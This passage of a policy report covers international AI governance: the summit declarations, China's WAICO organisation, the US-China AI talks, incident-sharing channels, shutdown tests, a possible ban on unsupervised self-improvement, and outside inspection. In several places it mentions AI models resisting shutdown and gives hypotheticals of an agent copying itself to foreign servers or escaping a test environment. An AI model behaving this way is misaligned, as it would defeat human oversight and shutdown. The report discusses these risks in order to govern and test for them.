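| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, UAE | AI that evades oversight, or copies and adapts itself without approval |
| Paris, February 2025 | China and India, among others | A general call for safe AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | All except Qatar | None |

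The wording therefore became stronger between Bletchley and Seoul but was gone by New Delhi. One possible reason is the number of participants, since a text that about 90 parties must accept tends to leave out anything one of them dislikes. But the Bletchley declaration mentioned catastrophic harm even though both the United States and China took part.

The host's priorities probably mattered more. The Week writes that India "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development. Indian officials knew about loss of control, which their guidelines had discussed three months earlier. The summit focused on affordable computing power, skills and useful applications, as they wanted.

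### Rival forums and their members

Between summits, governments can use several other forums. Their membership differs a good deal:

| Forum | Which of the seven belong | Latest major step |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All, as UN members | First session of the dialogue, July 2026 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | Russia, China, India, UAE | The statement itself, 2025 |
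| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Russia, China | China's ratification, November 2026 |
| Hiroshima AI Process | Japan | Company reports on following its code, since 2025 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Japan, as a founding member | New name, December 2025 |

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Magliveras, a professor of international law, doubts that they will achieve much (2026). He argues that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and points out that nobody there is discussing a treaty. The panel could still be useful without a treaty. If scientists from rival countries agreed that current models sometimes resist shutdown, a government would find it harder to dismiss the finding as foreign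 propaganda.

China has built its own forum. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative combined respect for national sovereignty with the idea of AI as a global public good under the UN, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. In July 2025 China followed it with a global action plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, sees China turning in these years from building infrastructure and technical standards abroad towards reshaping global norms and institutions.

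The result is WAICO. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. There were 29 signatories that day, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) puts the number of founding members at 38. Members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. Oman and Iran are the only Gulf countries that have joined. SESEC's list of members does not include Japan, India, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates or Qatar.

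The agreement covers only civilian AI. Members are to address AI risks together, but the functions Magliveras lists are mostly about development. They include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, training people, encouraging open-source AI, and aligning technical standards. The list does not include inspecting models. SESEC adds that most members have limited technical ability, so WAICO is better placed to spread Chinese tools and standards than to restrain frontier developers.

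WAICO's council can outvote a member, which is unusual in this field. It must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so at least 26 of the 38 must attend, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision.

Magliveras worries more about the organisation's early days, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. A council of three would have a quorum of two, and he warns that a single vote could then decide a matter. This could happen only if the other member abstained, because one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify, so the organisation then needed two more ratifications.

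WAICO's membership only partly supports some commentators' view that it is an offshoot of BRICS, which issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. India and the Emirates belong to BRICS but have stayed out of WAICO. Both want American chips, and India also wants a leading voice, which it would be less likely to have in an organisation based in Shanghai.

Japan has worked mainly through the G7. The Hiroshima AI Process, begun under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union promised to help put the code into practice, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Of the seven governments covered in this report, only Japan was in that group. The code addresses companies, so a state can support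 it without giving up any authority.

The same leaders announced that they aimed to build a network of AI safety institutes. The network started in November 2024 with ten members, and in December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science". Model testing can continue under the new name, but the change fits the summits' move away from safety language.

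### What China and the United States have discussed

US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, and it is fairly clear what would break it, but it includes no way to check whether either side has kept to it.

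Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks took place in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of AI guardrails.

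*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments announced the results in separate texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", which China's State Council called an AI dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents".

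The American text uses "Super Intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for all AI, including a chatbot that recommends recipes. Someone who read only that text might wrongly think the two countries had agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. The two texts agree on the subject, but neither quoted passage defines "incident".

In Washington, Xi repeated the Chinese framework's aim of keeping AI "always under human control". Stan (2026) reports this in *'Always under human control'*, along with China's account of the talks, in which Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Unlike the phrase about control, "misuse and abuse" refers only to what people do with AI.

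On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen the following week, to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two sides had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The same article reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

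A week after Bessent's speech, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications, which might provide a model for the channel.

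### Sharing incident reports

Sharing reports of AI incidents has the most support in the documents of any measure that governments might agree on. Japan's safety institute already has the task of collecting and sharing information about incidents abroad. India's guidelines propose a national incident database with no penalties for those who report. The Seoul leaders' statement of intent, which Japan joined, mentions "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". China has agreed to the channel with the United States, and its framework describes models that resisted shutdown.

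If a Chinese delivery company's AI agent copied itself to rented servers in Oregon, a warning from Beijing with the servers' addresses would let American officials find the copies and switch them off. China would lose little by sending the warning, and the Americans could verify it immediately by checking the servers.

It is harder to get a near miss inside a laboratory reported abroad. If an agent breaks out of its test environment in Shanghai or Moscow and staff catch it within an hour, nobody in other countries will know unless they are told. Reporting it would reveal what the laboratory is working on and might embarrass the government. Secrecy is the obstacle, and even Russia's voluntary ethics code protects it.

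A government that receives no reports therefore cannot tell whether any incidents have occurred. An agreement could reduce the problem by defining what countries must report. The definition in India's glossary, which covers near misses, would be a good starting point. Checking for missing reports would still depend on whistleblowers, leaks or inspectors.

### Common tests

Shared tests also have broad support. At Bletchley, China and the others agreed to work on "tools for safety testing". The ministers in Seoul planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines together. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, and WAICO is supposed to align its members' technical standards. Russia has joined fewer of these efforts than the others, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which recognises a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons.

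Deciding what to test is difficult. China tests models for political content and Russia checks its favoured models for traditional values, but Japan and India would not adopt either test. The Seoul ministers recognised the need for methods that consider "cultural and linguistic diversity". That could mean checking how a model treats Indian surnames, but a government could also use the phrase to justify a censorship test.

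Tests of human control avoid most of this. A shutdown test, for instance, could work like this:

1. The testers give an AI agent a long task, such as reorganising a company's files.
2. Partway through, they order it to stop.
3. They record whether it stops, delays, or interferes with the command.
4. They repeat the test many times, with different tasks and without making it obvious that it is a test.

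The result doesn't depend on any country's political values, but the countries would need to agree on how many trials to run, because rare failures are easy to miss. If a model fails to follow the order once in 1,000 times on average, 1,000 independent trials would show no failure about 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). With 3,000 trials, the figure falls to about 5%.

Each country could run such tests at home and publish the results, but others would have to trust that the developer used the same model that was tested. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the model's parameters, would partly solve this. Changing even one parameter changes the code, so an inspector could compare the tested model's fingerprint with the running model's. But someone trustworthy would have to take the second fingerprint, and comparing fingerprints would not reveal changes to the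 software around the model.

Tests for dangerous knowledge are harder to share than shutdown tests. A good test of a model's hacking ability may contain techniques that attackers would want, and rivals would learn from a country's results how capable its models are. Governments might exchange testing methods but keep the questions secret.

### A ban on unsupervised self-improvement

No government discussed here has proposed banning AI that improves itself without supervision, but some of the documents contain wording that a ban could use. In Seoul, ministers from India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates treated adaptation "without explicit human approval" as a possible severe risk. China's framework calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement. The title of Russia's clause 2.9 refers to controlling it, and another clause would let people cancel an AI's significant decisions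 at any stage.

Several of these governments' principles weigh against a ban on automated AI research. India puts innovation before restraint, and China's framework makes innovation its first priority. Japan presents "AI creating AI" as progress and wants more research by AI agents. Governments that think they are behind have a further reason to refuse a ban, because it could look to them like a way of keeping the leaders in front. Russia's researchers are short of computing power and Japan is short of workers, and automated research might help both countries catch up.

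A narrower rule would be easier to accept. It would let developers use AI to suggest and test changes to a training method, as long as a named person approved each change before it was used to train the next model. The rule would not restrict most automated research.

Even this rule would be hard to verify, because a data centre uses the same chips and electricity whether or not humans approve the training. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to monitor, because very large runs need a lot of power, but monitoring it would not show who approved what. Inspectors would need the developer's records and probably interviews with staff. They would also have to judge whether the approval was real, since the records could look complete even if an engineer had accepted 2,000 changes in an afternoon with very little supervision of the work.

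WAICO and the Russian ethics code cover only civilian AI. If a ban had the same limit, a government could also move a forbidden project to a military laboratory.

### Outside inspection

Inspection would answer many of the questions that the other measures leave open, but it has the least support. In Seoul, ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries. "External" means outside the company, so a British developer could meet this standard by having the British institute evaluate its model. The Emirates' 2024 position goes furthest, calling for checkpoints in AI tools that would let governments verify compliance, but like the Seoul text, it gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a laboratory.

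Self-sufficiency is the main obstacle. The Russian government reserves its special categories for models with Russian owners and data centres, and Putin fears technology that foreigners can switch off. China's draft export controls would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive data. If an inspector took a copy of such a model abroad to test it, Chinese officials might well treat that as an export.

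Data embassies would add a legal obstacle to inspections. If Kenya ran an AI agent in its hub near Riyadh, Saudi Arabia could not admit inspectors unless an agreement between the two governments already allowed it.

Some kinds of inspection would reveal less. Foreign testers could bring their questions to the developer's building, run them on a computer with no outside connection, and leave with only the scores. Or a national institute could do the testing while foreign observers watched. The inspectors would need to know that they are testing the right model, and the developer would need to know that the inspectors have not copied it.

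### Is "human control" a basis for agreement?

An optimist about international agreement could point to language that governments already share. China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates accepted wording on control at Bletchley. Xi wants AI "always under human control", and Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command". Governments that agree on an aim can negotiate over how to achieve it, even if they distrust each other. Biden and Xi, for example, agreed on human control of nuclear decisions when relations were poor.

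Sceptics reply that the phrase "human control" is too vague to bind anyone. India wants human control "as far as possible", while Japan is still considering whether people should approve decisions, monitor them or merely keep the initiative. If a port's AI agent assigned every crane and a manager read a monthly report, governments could disagree about whether that was human control. The nuclear statement avoided this problem by covering only one decision, which also makes it a poor model for AI in general.

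The New Delhi declaration, the most recent common text adopted by nearly all these governments, further supports the sceptics because it leaves out human control altogether. Optimists can fairly answer that India chose a different subject for its summit, and that China and the United States returned to human control within months. So far, though, the two countries have only made plans to talk and have not agreed on a shared definition.

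Coverage of the US-China channel compares it to the nuclear hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. The hotline did not limit weapons or require inspections. Limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972, verified mostly by satellite, and extensive on-site inspections came with a treaty in 1987. On this precedent, a vague and unverified first step can be worth taking, and inspections may follow later.

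The comparison has weaknesses. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. The governments that used the hotline also owned the missiles, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI, so a government may learn of an incident late or not at all. Inspections began twenty-four years after the hotline, which is a long time if AI keeps advancing at its present speed.

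Contrary to the sceptics' other claim, only some kinds of sovereignty rule out inspection. Japan wants to be able to choose between suppliers, and test results from foreign institutes would help it choose. India wants an equal voice abroad, which gives it a reason to help design an inspection scheme. The Emirati group G42 removed Chinese equipment to satisfy American concerns, so even a company with strong state backing will accept foreign conditions in return for something valuable.

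Russia and China are the difficult cases because they want technology that foreigners cannot withhold. China matters more because it has frontier developers, while Russia has few models of its own. Offering American chips in exchange for inspections might once have been useful, but the offer becomes less attractive as China gets better at making its own chips.

The shared language therefore seems enough for countries to agree on warnings about an AI system that has already crossed a border and on a common shutdown test, without settling what "human control" means everywhere. The warnings need little trust, and each country can run the test on its own models. The shared language does not seem enough for a ban on unsupervised self-improvement, which would need an exact definition and access to developers' records. Neither the documents nor the talks have come close to providing these.
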